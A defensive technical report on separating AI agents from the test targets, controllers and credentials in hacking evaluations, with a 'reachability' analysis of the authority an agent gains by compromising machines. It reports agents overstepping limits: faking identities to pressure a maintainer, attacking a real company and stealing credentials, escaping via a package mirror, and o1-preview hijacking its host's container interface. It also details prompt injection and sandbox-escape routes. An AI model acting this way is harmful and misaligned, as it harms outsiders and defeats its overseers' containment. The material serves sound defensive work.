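# Separating AI Agents from the Systems They Test and the Credentials They Use

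## The parts of an agent system and what must be kept apart

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. An agent that runs commands can use whatever those commands can reach. AI developers and government institutes ask agents to attack computers, mostly to measure a new model's hacking ability before its release, and companies use them to look for security holes in their own systems. Such a test needs somewhere for the agent's commands to run, a machine to attack, a network between them and usually a few passwords and keys. These parts must be arranged so that a successful attack on the test machine doesn't give the agent access to anything outside the test.

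Suppose a company asks an agent to break into a test server. The server runs an old web application with a known vulnerability, and its disk holds a short secret string, called the flag, that proves a break-in. The agent gets in through the vulnerability and reads the flag. In a neighbouring directory it also finds a key to the company's cloud account, because the engineer who built the server copied its disk from a machine in daily use. Anyone with that key can read customer records, rent machines at the company's expense or delete backups. No barrier around the agent failed. The agent did what the company asked, and the company had left the key on the server it asked the agent to break into.

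### The parts, and the path of one command

The *controller* is the trusted program that calls the model, reads its requests and sends out commands to be run. Engineers also call it the harness or, confusingly, the runner. The *tool runner* is the environment where the commands run. It is a *sandbox* if something outside it restricts its access to the host machine, the network and data. The *target* is the machine or service that the agent must test or attack, often a deliberately vulnerable one. A *supporting service* is a shared system that the test relies on but does not cover, such as a mirror that supplies software packages. A *credential* is a secret or token that proves an identity to a service, such as a password or an API key. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, with its own sandbox and target.

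A component's *authority* is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through others. For example, a machine with no internet connection still has some authority over the internet if it can get another machine to fetch pages for it.

A language model only produces text, so other software must carry out its actions. Suppose an agent needs a list of the files in a directory. The controller sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model's reply contains a structured request that names a tool and gives its input, here a command that lists the directory. The controller passes the command to the tool runner, where the operating system executes it with whatever user account, files and network connections that environment has. The controller receives the output as text, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. *Scaling Managed Agents*,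 an engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, summarizes the exchange as `execute(name, input) → string`.

The parts of an agent therefore run in different places. The model runs on its provider's servers, the controller runs somewhere else, and only the commands run on the tool runner. When people talk about putting an agent in a sandbox, they usually mean running its commands there. A single tool can also be split between the controller and the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a tool's own code runs with the controller, and only the work it explicitly passes on runs in the sandbox. A tool whose own code fetches a web page therefore uses the controller's network connection, no matter how restrictive the sandbox is.

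### One evaluation, laid out twice

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a team wants to know whether an agent can break into a small web shop. The evaluation has a controller, an attack machine where the agent's commands run, and a vulnerable web server that hosts the shop and holds the flag. A package mirror, an internal copy of public software packages, lets the agent install tools without using the internet. A results store keeps the transcripts and scores from all the team's evaluations.

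In the quick version, the team rents one cloud machine and runs the controller on it. The agent's commands run there too, as ordinary processes under the same user account, so there is no separate "attack machine". The web server runs in a container on the same machine. The mirror and the results store are on the same internal network as this machine, along with other teams' computers. The controller reads its key for the model provider from a file, and the cloud provider gives the machine an identity that lets any program on it write to the results store.

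In this arrangement, the agent does not need to attack anything to reach what it shouldn't. A routine command that lists files may reveal the model key, another command can change the agent's own score, and the agent can connect directly to neighbouring computers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes putting the controller in the same container as its working files as a common choice. Anthropic started this way when it built its hosted agent service, because file edits were simple and there were no boundaries between services to design. But code that Claude generated ran in the same container as credentials, so hostile instructions only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the credentials. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rules the arrangement out. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that its evaluation platform does not allow an agent's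 commands to run as the controller's own user, because the commands would have access to the controller's credentials and files. The platform has no setting to turn this restriction off.

In the separated version, the controller has its own machine and network. Each run gets a fresh attack machine and a fresh web server. The team permits these exchanges and closes every other path:

| Who starts it | With whom | What crosses |
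|---|---|---|
| Controller | Model provider | The conversation goes out; text and tool requests come back |
| Controller | Attack machine | Commands and files go in; output comes back as text |
| Controller | Web server | The flag, before the run starts |
| Attack machine | Web server | Any traffic at all, attacks included |
| Attack machine | Package mirror | Requests for packages go out; package files come back |
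| Controller | Results store | The transcript and the score |

The web server can answer the attack machine but cannot open a connection to anything. The attack machine cannot reach the controller, the results store or the internet. Only the controller holds credentials, one for the model provider and one for the results store. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a working system with the same separation. A trusted program makes every call to the model, and the sandbox has no model key and no internet access unless someone opts in to internet access.

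If the agent compromises the web server, it gains the server's files and its place on the network. These give it only the flag, some made-up customer records and a connection to a machine it already controlled. Two rows of the table still show possible risks. The agent can shape command output, which flows into the trusted controller. The mirror serves many runs at once, so whatever one agent does to it may affect the others.

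Separation takes effort to set up, but it can also make an agent system respond faster. When Anthropic moved its controller out of the container, the median time to a session's first output fell by roughly 60 per cent, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use.

### What the layout has to withstand

The threat model covers agents that pursue their score by means nobody intended, agents diverted from their task by hostile text, and accidents. It excludes malicious operators, because anyone who controls the system's layout can undo the separation.

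An agent trying to complete a task can take actions far outside what its operators intended. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of those runs. In the worst sequence, an agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone; it was trying to solve the challenge. A faulty prompt explains part of this behaviour, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

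In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its operator had written them. In the web-shop evaluation, the instructions could be in a product review or a package description. Models have become good at resisting these attacks, but some still succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on one benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, rising to 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The same post describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. The prompt came through the user, so nothing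 in it showed that someone else had written it.

The accidents are no less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment. In one test, the fictional target company shared its name with a real web domain. Over four runs, Claude attacked the real company, extracted credentials for its applications and infrastructure, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic found this and two other incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

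A separate defence for each kind of trouble would require knowing the cause in advance, and these cases are hard to sort even afterwards. An accident put Claude within reach of the real company, but in all four runs Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, and that did not make it stop. When AISI published its report, it still could not say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world. The cause also hardly matters at the boundary, because a connection to a stranger's server consists of the same packets whether a bad prompt, a planted instruction or a typing error produced it. Anthropic points out that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can carry them out of it, whatever the cause.

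The causes do differ in how strong a barrier they require. A network that is closed by default stops most accidents. A capable agent trying to raise its score may look for flaws in the barrier, as agents at OpenAI did in 2026 when they reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability in a package mirror. A single layout for all the causes therefore has to hold against the most persistent agent. That standard has risen quickly. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern and left models that attack their own sandboxes to future research, but OpenAI's agents were attacking theirs within a year.

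### Tooling, host and network, and then credentials

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. *Tooling* isolation restricts which tools the model can call and whether it can execute code. *Host* isolation keeps the model from escaping to or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls what the model can exchange with other systems, including the internet. In the web-shop evaluation, the agent's only tool runs commands on the attack machine. This is a virtual machine with its own operating system, and the network carries only the traffic listed in the table.

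Strong separation on one axis does not make up for weak separation on another. In AISI's July incident, the host axis was not breached. The agents worked inside virtual machines and none tried to break out, but they did their damage through an internet connection that AISI had opened on purpose so they could download tools. A failure on the tooling axis can be just as hard to notice. Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, and METR warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern those tools. If the web shop's team turned on such a search tool, its agent could reach the internet even with every firewall rule in place.

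Credentials need separate treatment because they can be copied out of the sandbox and used elsewhere. Suppose the test server with the cloud key is in the separated layout, and the agent prints the file that contains the key. Neither that server nor the attack machine can reach the cloud account, so the key can't be used from either. But the printed text is command output, so permitted paths carry it to the controller, then to the model provider as part of the conversation, and then into the results store with the transcript. Network isolation only delays the harm, because the key is still valid and anyone who reads it in one of those places and can reach the cloud service can use it.

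A credential also determines what its holder may do at a destination the network allows. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, describes a consumer's agent that had legitimate access to a gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation unprompted (CoSAI, 2026). A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent crossed no isolation boundary. Much of the fault lay with the gym, whose system did not check whose booking the agent was cancelling. An agent's operator cannot fix other people's servers, but can limit which credentials the agent can reach and what each one permits.

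### Limiting what can happen, judging what does

Everything described so far is *separation*, which limits what can happen and is set up before anyone knows what the agent will attempt. *Monitoring* and *approval* involve judging particular actions. A monitor checks actions during or after the run and raises an alarm. An approver, human or automatic, allows or refuses each proposed action.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users for permission at each step. They approved about 93 per cent of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The automatic reviewer that replaced this process catches roughly 83 per cent of overeager actions before they execute, which is useful but still a weak barrier against repeated attempts. If an agent made ten such attempts and the reviewer caught each with that probability,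 independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a refusal may end the run, but repeated attempts still improve the agent's chances. If a network path does not exist, the agent cannot use it however many times it tries.

Someone also has to act on alarms in time. AISI's staff stopped its evaluation within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, which was not designed to follow evaluations. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a running evaluation and decided not to stop it. Two weeks later, agents from OpenAI's evaluations broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

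Separated systems still need monitoring. Anthropic believed that its test environments had no internet access, and learned otherwise by reading transcripts. METR writes, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does," and recommends adding live human approval for high-risk runs. The web-shop layout allows any traffic from the attack machine to the web server, because the test consists of that traffic. If the agent finds a way to forge the flag instead of breaking in, the layout will allow every packet it sends, and only someone who reads the transcript will notice.

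## How an agent acquires the privileges of a machine it breaks into

An agent that breaks into a machine can use the machine's files, its network connections and the accounts the machine can log in to. An operator who checks only the restrictions on the agent's own sandbox will miss this access. The concepts for working out what an intruder gains come from research between the 1970s and the early 2000s on borrowed programs, shared computers and viruses.

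### Permission and authority

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read a file. A program's authority includes both what its permissions let it do directly and what it can bring about through other programs. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) illustrates the difference with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although he never has permission. Bob's authority therefore depends on what Alice may read, whether she can send him messages, and how she behaves.

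In the separated version of the web-shop evaluation, the attack machine has permission to request packages from the mirror. Its authority also includes anything it can get the mirror to do, which its own firewall rules do not cover.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle is ambiguous, because "privilege" could mean permission or authority. Suppose a server's only permission is to send requests to an internal tool that administers every computer in the company. An audit that counted the server's permissions would miss the danger, because the tool gives it authority over all those computers.

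### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Programs get much of their authority from where they run. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority and defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Unix file permissions are an example. A program requests a file without presenting a credential, and the operating system checks only the user account that the program runs under. An intruder who gets code running under that account can therefore open the account's files without a password.

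*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any credentials and permissions automatically available where an agent runs. That includes keys stored in files, which a program has to select and present. An intruder gets both these keys and the privileges that don't require that step, so an operator has to look for both.

Ambient authority also lets people misuse a program without taking control of it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file, and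 the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

The compiler had authority from both the customer and the staff, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. Miller and colleagues generalise from this case, defining a deputy as a program that must manage authority from several sources and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately.

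Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. A customer without access to the billing file could not have passed the compiler a capability for it. Having the compiler check file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had good reasons to write there.

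The web shop could also contain a deputy, such as a feature that fetches a product picture from any address a customer types in. The server makes that request from its own place on the network, so the agent could use the feature to read pages on internal machines that accept connections from the server but not from outside. The agent would gain part of the server's authority without running any commands on it.

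Like the compiler, an agent can act on instructions from two sources. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies these as the person who installed the agent and whatever outside document or tool description it retrieved last. The agent runs commands, uses inherited credentials and makes network connections under one identity, so the operating system cannot distinguish which source a command serves.

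### The argument and its weak points

The case for worrying about targets rests on three premises:

1. The team builds the target so that an attacker can take control of it.
2. Whoever controls a machine can do whatever that machine can do.
3. The target can do things that the test does not require.

It follows that an agent that succeeds at the test can do those things too.

The designers of a hacking test deliberately make the target vulnerable, but they cannot count on the agent breaking in by the route they planned. When OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 models on hacking challenges, most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. An agent that takes an unplanned route may also gain more access than the exercise called for. A company that has an agent attack one of its own live systems should prepare for the attack to succeed, because it cannot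 know the outcome beforehand.

An agent that controls a machine has all of the machine's privileges, almost by definition. Other computers receive only the machine's requests, which look the same whoever is behind them. The agent also gains any privileges the machine acquires later. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes how this works with Kerberos, a widely used login system. When an employee logs in, her computer stores a ticket that lets it act on her behalf on other machines. An intruder already on the computer can wait for her to log in and then use her ticket.

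A break-in often gives an agent less than full control of the machine. A web application normally runs under a limited account that cannot read the administrator's files, and an agent that exploits the application gets only that account. But a limited account can still do a great deal. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a game. On an ordinary computer it runs with all of the player's authority, so it could search the player's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. Similarly, a web server's limited account can usually open the same network connections as the rest of the machine, and it can read the database password that the application uses.

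The agent may also find a second flaw that gives the limited account administrator privileges. Finding such flaws is often one of the skills the team wants to measure in a hacking test. The team can rely on the account's limits to protect only secrets that the account can neither read nor use, and only as far as the team trusts the operating system to enforce those limits.

Operators can limit a machine's privileges by requiring a second approval from somewhere else. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys. If a backup service deletes nothing until a second person, using another system, confirms the request, then neither a server that can request deletions nor an intruder on that server has the authority to delete.

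The operator has the most influence over the third premise because they decide what the target can do. If the target can do only what the test requires, the agent gains nothing extra by breaking in.

An agent can use the extra authority it gains from a machine even if nobody told it to look further than the flag. Clear instructions may make it less likely to do so, but they are a poor substitute for removing the authority. After agents from its evaluations broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI warned that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Meta, like Anthropic, has said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Looking further can also be an ordinary part of the task, because an agent that searches a server for a flag has to open files and directories, and one of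 them may contain a key.

### Where a machine's extra authority comes from

Stored secrets are the most familiar source of these privileges. Programs often keep passwords and keys in configuration files or environment variables, which are named settings that a program passes to every program it starts. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares AI agents to operating systems, found that the agents it examined kept their credentials in these places without isolating them. Every tool and sub-agent inherited the credentials, and any program running under the same user account could read them.

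A stored secret may also permit much more than the machine uses it for. The web shop might use a storage key only to load pictures, even though the key also allows deletion. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) therefore assumes that a compromised tool server can exercise the full scope of its credentials. A copied secret keeps working after the test ends, until someone revokes it.

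Cloud machines often have their own identity, with credentials that need not be stored on disk. A machine can fetch temporary credentials for its identity from the cloud provider's metadata service. Unless the operator blocks or restricts the service's address, any program on the machine can usually use it, even one running under a limited account. The credentials expire, but an intruder who still controls the machine can fetch new ones. A team that searches the target's disk for secrets before a test will not find this source of credentials.

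A machine's position on the network can give it authority without any credential. Some internal databases and administration pages accept every connection from certain addresses, because whoever set them up assumed that only colleagues would connect from them. An intruder cannot copy this authority and loses it when they lose access to the machine. But it is hard to list in advance, because inspecting the target does not reveal it. The rule that grants it is on another computer, or there is no rule and the other computer lacks a password.

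The most powerful privileges come from a management interface of the host, the machine on which the target runs. Many targets run in containers, isolated environments that share the host's operating system. A service on the host starts, stops and inspects these containers. Anyone who can send commands to that service controls the other containers and can often gain the host administrator's privileges. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) reports some form of escape to the host with 10 of 12 security-testing agents, either because the controller ran directly on the host or because containers had extra privileges.

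### The reachability rule

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson considered this impractical because it would rule out even routine calls to the operating system. He instead proposed a rule he called transitivity, under which if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too.

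Lampson wrote about data leaks, but his reasoning applies equally to other kinds of harm. A team that confines an agent's commands but lets them contact a vulnerable server must confine the server too, because nobody can trust a server built for an attacker to take over.

Applying this reasoning repeatedly gives a rule for finding an agent's full authority. Start with what the tool runner may do. Add the authority of every component that the agent could reach and take over. Then look again with the larger set, and repeat until nothing is added. If P(c) stands for everything that component c may do directly, and Aₙ for the agent's authority after n rounds, then:

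A₀ = P(tool runner)

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ together with P(c) for every component c that an agent with authority Aₙ could reach and take over

The process must end because the system has a finite number of components. An agent can take over a component by exploiting a flaw in it or by finding a credential that controls it. If the agent can only trick the component into certain actions, as the customer did with Tymshare's compiler, the team adds only those actions.

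The team still has to judge which components the agent could take over. The cautious choice is to count every component it can reach. Miller and Shapiro explain that such a conservative bound gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The "no" holds however the programs behave, because they have no path to use. A team can get a narrower answer by assuming that some programs will work as designed, but that answer is only as reliable as the assumption. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes an agent's current authority from its eventual authority. Firewall settings at the start of a run show something close to current authority, while the rule gives a limit on eventual authority.

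The table applies the rule to both versions of the web-shop evaluation.

| Component | What it adds in the quick version | What it adds in the separated version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool runner (the start) | The controller's files and model key, the machine's cloud identity, and its network connections | Traffic to the web server and package requests to the mirror |
| Web server | The flag and the shop's data | The flag and made-up customer records |
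| Controller | Control of the conversation, the transcript and the score | Nothing, because the attack machine cannot connect to it |
| Host | Its administrator's powers, through the container-management service | Nothing, unless the agent escapes from its virtual machine |
| Results store | Write access, perhaps including other evaluations' scores | Nothing, because only the controller can connect to it |
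| Package mirror | The ability to send altered packages to its other users | Nothing if it withstands attack; otherwise, a way to affect other runs |
| Other teams' computers | Their files, stored logins and connections | Nothing, because there is no path to them |

In the quick version, the agent has most of this authority before it attacks anything, because its commands run under the controller's account. That account also starts the web server's container, so the agent can send commands to the container-management service. Breaking into the web server, the one machine the team expected the agent to break into, adds almost no authority. The next round covers the neighbouring computers. If one of them has a known flaw or accepts connections without a password, the agent gains the logins stored there, which may open further machines in later rounds. The team cannot tell where this process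 stops without examining the whole internal network.

In the separated version, the first round adds only what is on the web server. The server cannot open connections, so the process stops there if the mirror withstands attack. If the agent can take over the mirror, a second round must add the mirror's other users and any internet connection it uses to fetch new packages. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a mirror's connection to pursue outside systems they believed might contain answers to their tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

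Each round has to include everything the agent has gained so far, because two items that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. In the separated version, a cloud key left on the web server is useless to the agent at first, because the agent has no path to the cloud service. If the agent then takes over a mirror with an internet connection, it can use the key to gain the whole cloud account. A team that examined the two machines one at a time would miss this risk, because the server cannot use the key and the mirror's connection alone gives access to nothing private.

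Dunagan and colleagues similarly analysed a real organisation with almost 200,000 computers, using eight and a half days of login records from March 2007. They drew a graph with an arrow wherever one computer, account or group could control another. For example, an arrow led from a computer to each user who logged in to it, and from each user to the computers that user administered. From 981 of 1,000 computers picked at random from those with logins, an intruder could follow the arrows to more than 1,000 others. The danger came from the combination of ordinary logins, group memberships and administrator rights.

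The researchers' software suggested changes to the configuration, and after ten rounds of accepted changes only 41 of 1,000 starting points led to more than 1,000 computers. The figure was still over 240 when they instead applied two simpler rules, removing administrator rights from the groups that combined many members with many machines and limiting powerful accounts to one computer each. The researchers calculated these effects from the graph without attacking any computers, and they assumed that an intruder could follow every arrow. They also studied only one office network, so the percentages do not apply to agent evaluations. But the comparison is good evidence for tracing whole paths, since the simpler rules applied to one group or account at a time and left many paths open.

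### The o1-preview case

In September 2024, OpenAI described an agent that gained authority over its host during a test of o1-preview. The agent had to exploit software in a container on the challenge network, but a bug in the test infrastructure kept the container from starting. When the agent could not connect, it suspected a problem with the network's naming system and scanned the network. It found the host's container-management interface, which a misconfiguration had left open. It used the interface to list the containers, identify the broken one and briefly try to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container with a different start command and read the flag from the copy's logs.

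The agent never broke into its target, which was not running. It reached the host directly from the network where its commands ran, so a team that checked only the target's privileges would have missed this route. The agent also needed little hacking skill, because the interface accepted its commands. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as low risk. A version of the model with about the same ability, given 12 attempts at each challenge, solved 43 per cent of those at high-school level, none at college level and about 7 per cent at professional level.

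OpenAI states that the security of its infrastructure did not depend on the isolation between containers and their host, or on the boundary of the virtual machine that served as the host. It adds that the infrastructure "remained secure as it was designed to" despite the misconfiguration. Under the reachability rule, OpenAI had already allowed for an agent that controlled the host. That is sound planning, but OpenAI did not name the barrier it did rely on, so outsiders cannot tell where the agent's authority would have ended.

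OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also called the case an example of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. The test result was less protected than the infrastructure, since anyone who controlled the host could get the flag. A scoring program that checked only for the flag would have recorded a success, even though the agent never attacked the software it was supposed to exploit.

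## Keeping the controller and its host machine out of the agent's reach

In the o1-preview case, the agent took control of its host through an open interface, without having to break out of anything. A more capable agent might also break through the sandbox. A team therefore has to decide which programs run alongside the agent's commands and how hard the sandbox should be to escape. A strong sandbox does not protect a controller that runs inside it, and moving the controller outside helps little if the agent can take over the host.

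### Tool code that stays with the controller

In Inspect, the code for tools and scoring runs with the controller, except for any commands it sends to the sandbox. In an example from AISI, a tool that lists files sends its `ls` command to the sandbox with the line `sandbox().exec(["ls", dir])`.

Nothing forces the author of a tool to include such a line. These are simplified versions of two tools that fetch a web page:

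```python
async def fetch_inside(url):
    result = await sandbox().exec(["curl", url])
    return result.stdout

async def fetch_outside(url):
    response = await http_client.get(url)
    return response.text
```

If a team turns off the sandbox's network with `network_mode: none`, `fetch_inside` fails because it runs `curl` inside the sandbox, which has no connection. But `fetch_outside` still works, because the controller makes the request and the setting applies only to processes inside the container. Both tools take an address and return text, so they look the same to the model. In the web-shop evaluation, `fetch_outside` would let the agent read any page that the controller can reach, perhaps including pages on the results store. The tool would be a confused deputy, because the agent would choose the address and the controller would supply the network connection.

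Other products also run some tools outside the sandbox. Docker's sandboxes run each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Many agents get their tools from separate programs that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Docker runs a user's local MCP programs on the host, outside the microVM. Anthropic moved local MCP programs out of the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, because they were hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine updated. Some also had to work with databases and other software on the host.

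Some tools will therefore always run outside, and a team has to count what they can do as part of the agent's authority. A team can check this by asking what each tool could do with any input the model might choose. A tool that looks up a product number on one fixed server gives the agent much less authority than a tool that accepts any address.

### Running the whole agent inside the sandbox

Many agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are complete programs with a controller built in. The simplest way to contain one is to run the whole program in a sandbox, as in all the set-ups that Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares. The restrictions then cover the program's own tools as well as the commands it runs, so turning off the network would also stop `fetch_outside`. The drawback is that the agent's commands run in the same sandbox as the controller and anything it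 holds.

Cowork's first version also ran its controller inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw a security benefit in this, because no program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the sandbox. Claude Code has a program that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a planted instruction or a tired user's approval can get it to run a command without a sandbox. Anthropic later moved Cowork's controller out of the virtual machine, because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable. An outside controller can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts the files and network available to the code that Claude runs.

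AISI has a compromise for evaluating agents that come as complete programs. In the arrangement that AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes, the agent program runs in the sandbox and sends its model requests to a small proxy there, which relays them to Inspect outside. Inspect keeps the model key and records every model call. This leaves several things exposed:

- Any process in the sandbox can normally use the bridge to call the model.
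- Inspect does not run the agent program's own tools, so the transcript contains the program's account of what its commands returned, and that account may be false.
- An agent that gains root, the administrator account, inside the container can change the model's replies before the agent program receives them.

For a reliable record of tool calls, AISI recommends an agent whose tools Inspect runs itself.

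The bridge can also offer the agent tools that run on the host. By default, Inspect runs one of these tools only if the model requested it, once per request and with exactly the requested inputs, so another program in the sandbox cannot call it at will. This check does not work when Codex CLI is used with most current GPT models, because Codex CLI has the model write a script that calls the tools, so Inspect has no individual requests to match. The operator then has to turn off the check for those tools, and Inspect will run them for any call it receives.

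Anthropic's Managed Agents, the hosted service that originally ran everything in one container, separates the parts more completely. In the design Anthropic described in April 2026, the session record is a log that programs can add to but not rewrite, and it is kept apart from both the controller and the container. If a container fails, the controller reports the failure to Claude and can create another. If the controller fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic chose this design partly for reliability, but it also leaves code in the container no direct way to change the controller or erase the record of what it did.

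Anthropic also wanted to keep access tokens away from Claude's code, because an attacker who stole them could start new sessions without restrictions. It considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have relied on assumptions about what Claude could not do with a limited token, and Claude keeps improving. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends a similar division, with approvals, audit logs and billing on the controller's side. It says running the controller in the sandbox is convenient for prototypes.

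| Arrangement | What runs or sits beside the agent's commands | What those commands can affect outside |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one container | The controller, its credentials and the session record | Whatever the credentials allow |
| Agent program inside, Inspect's bridge to the outside | The agent program and its own tools | Model calls, any host tools on offer, and the transcript's account of what commands returned |
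| Controller outside (Inspect's own agents, Managed Agents) | Only the task's files and programs | The output that the controller reads, and the inputs to tools that run outside |

An outside controller is the better default for a hacking test, mainly because it prevents the agent from writing its own record. A team that wants to know what Codex CLI or Claude Code can do has to run that program and accept a less trustworthy transcript.

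### Tool output as a way back in

An outside controller still has to read output that the agent can shape, so it must treat that output as untrusted.

The simplest problem is a command that never stops printing, which could fill the controller's memory. By default, Inspect limits command output to 10 megabytes and file reads to 100 megabytes. Reading a file that is too large causes an error. AISI warns that with Inspect's built-in sandboxes, a command that prints too much still appears to succeed, but the controller receives only the last part of the output. A program that expects complete structured data may then get a fragment. An agent could also push early lines out of the record by printing enough afterwards, so an automatic check should not depend on a warning near the start. The limits work only if the software that connects Inspect to each kind of sandbox enforces them. AISI's *Sandboxes*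 asks developers of that software to do so, and a team that adopts a new kind of sandbox should test that the limits are enforced.

A flaw in the code that interprets the output is more serious, because it could let the agent run its own code in the controller. In August 2025, AISI described attacks from the sandbox on Inspect's Python code as a possible future risk. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that Inspect still had several openings of this general kind in October 2026:

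- Until 6 October, Inspect downloaded images from any address that appeared in the output of models from the company Mistral.
- Until 15 October, its function for reading files from a Docker sandbox unpacked archives on the host, although the agent controlled their contents. This could also fill the host's disk.
- Until late October, recomputing the scores in an old log could load program files that the log named, so anyone able to alter a log could influence which code ran.

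These entries record repairs and are not evidence that any agent exploited the flaws. Inspect already ran its controller outside the agent's environment, so the entries show how much work remains after a team has made that separation. AISI also advises keeping log directories out of the agent's reach and rescoring only logs that the team trusts.

A controller can also fetch something for the agent that the agent could not read itself. For example, if a scoring program reads a results file that the agent was supposed to write, the agent can replace that file with a symbolic link, which points to another file that its own account isn't allowed to open. If the controller reads with administrator privileges, it follows the link and returns the protected text. Since 28 October, file reads from Inspect's Docker sandboxes have used the sandbox's default account instead of a privileged copying function.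 That account may still be root, so anyone who writes a tool has to name the agent's account when reading on its behalf. Keeping the protected file out of the agent's container is safer. METR recommends putting reference solutions and hidden tests in a separate container that has no network connection but that the controller can still reach.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the most direct case, an attacker put a settings file containing a command in a code repository. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the folder's configuration. A controller has the same weakness if it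 loads settings from a folder that an earlier run could write to, and in an automated evaluation there may be no user to ask.

The controller then passes the output to the model, and that output may contain planted instructions. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic sends tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before the model sees them. A small, fast model can do this inspection. Anthropic prefers this to checking logs later, because the log of a successful attack may show only an authorised request. Automatic graders and monitors also read what the agent wrote, and a web browser may display it to a researcher. For models that may try to evade control, AISI recommends that the log viewer show what the agent wrote as plain text.

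The designers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, faced a similar problem. Its server needs administrator privileges, but it also has to interpret messages from people who have not yet proved who they are. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the server into two processes. The first has almost no privileges and handles messages from the network. When it needs a privileged operation, such as a password check, it sends a request to a small second process, which accepts only a short list of requests. An attacker who exploits a bug in the message-handling code gains control of the first process and can request only those few operations from the second.

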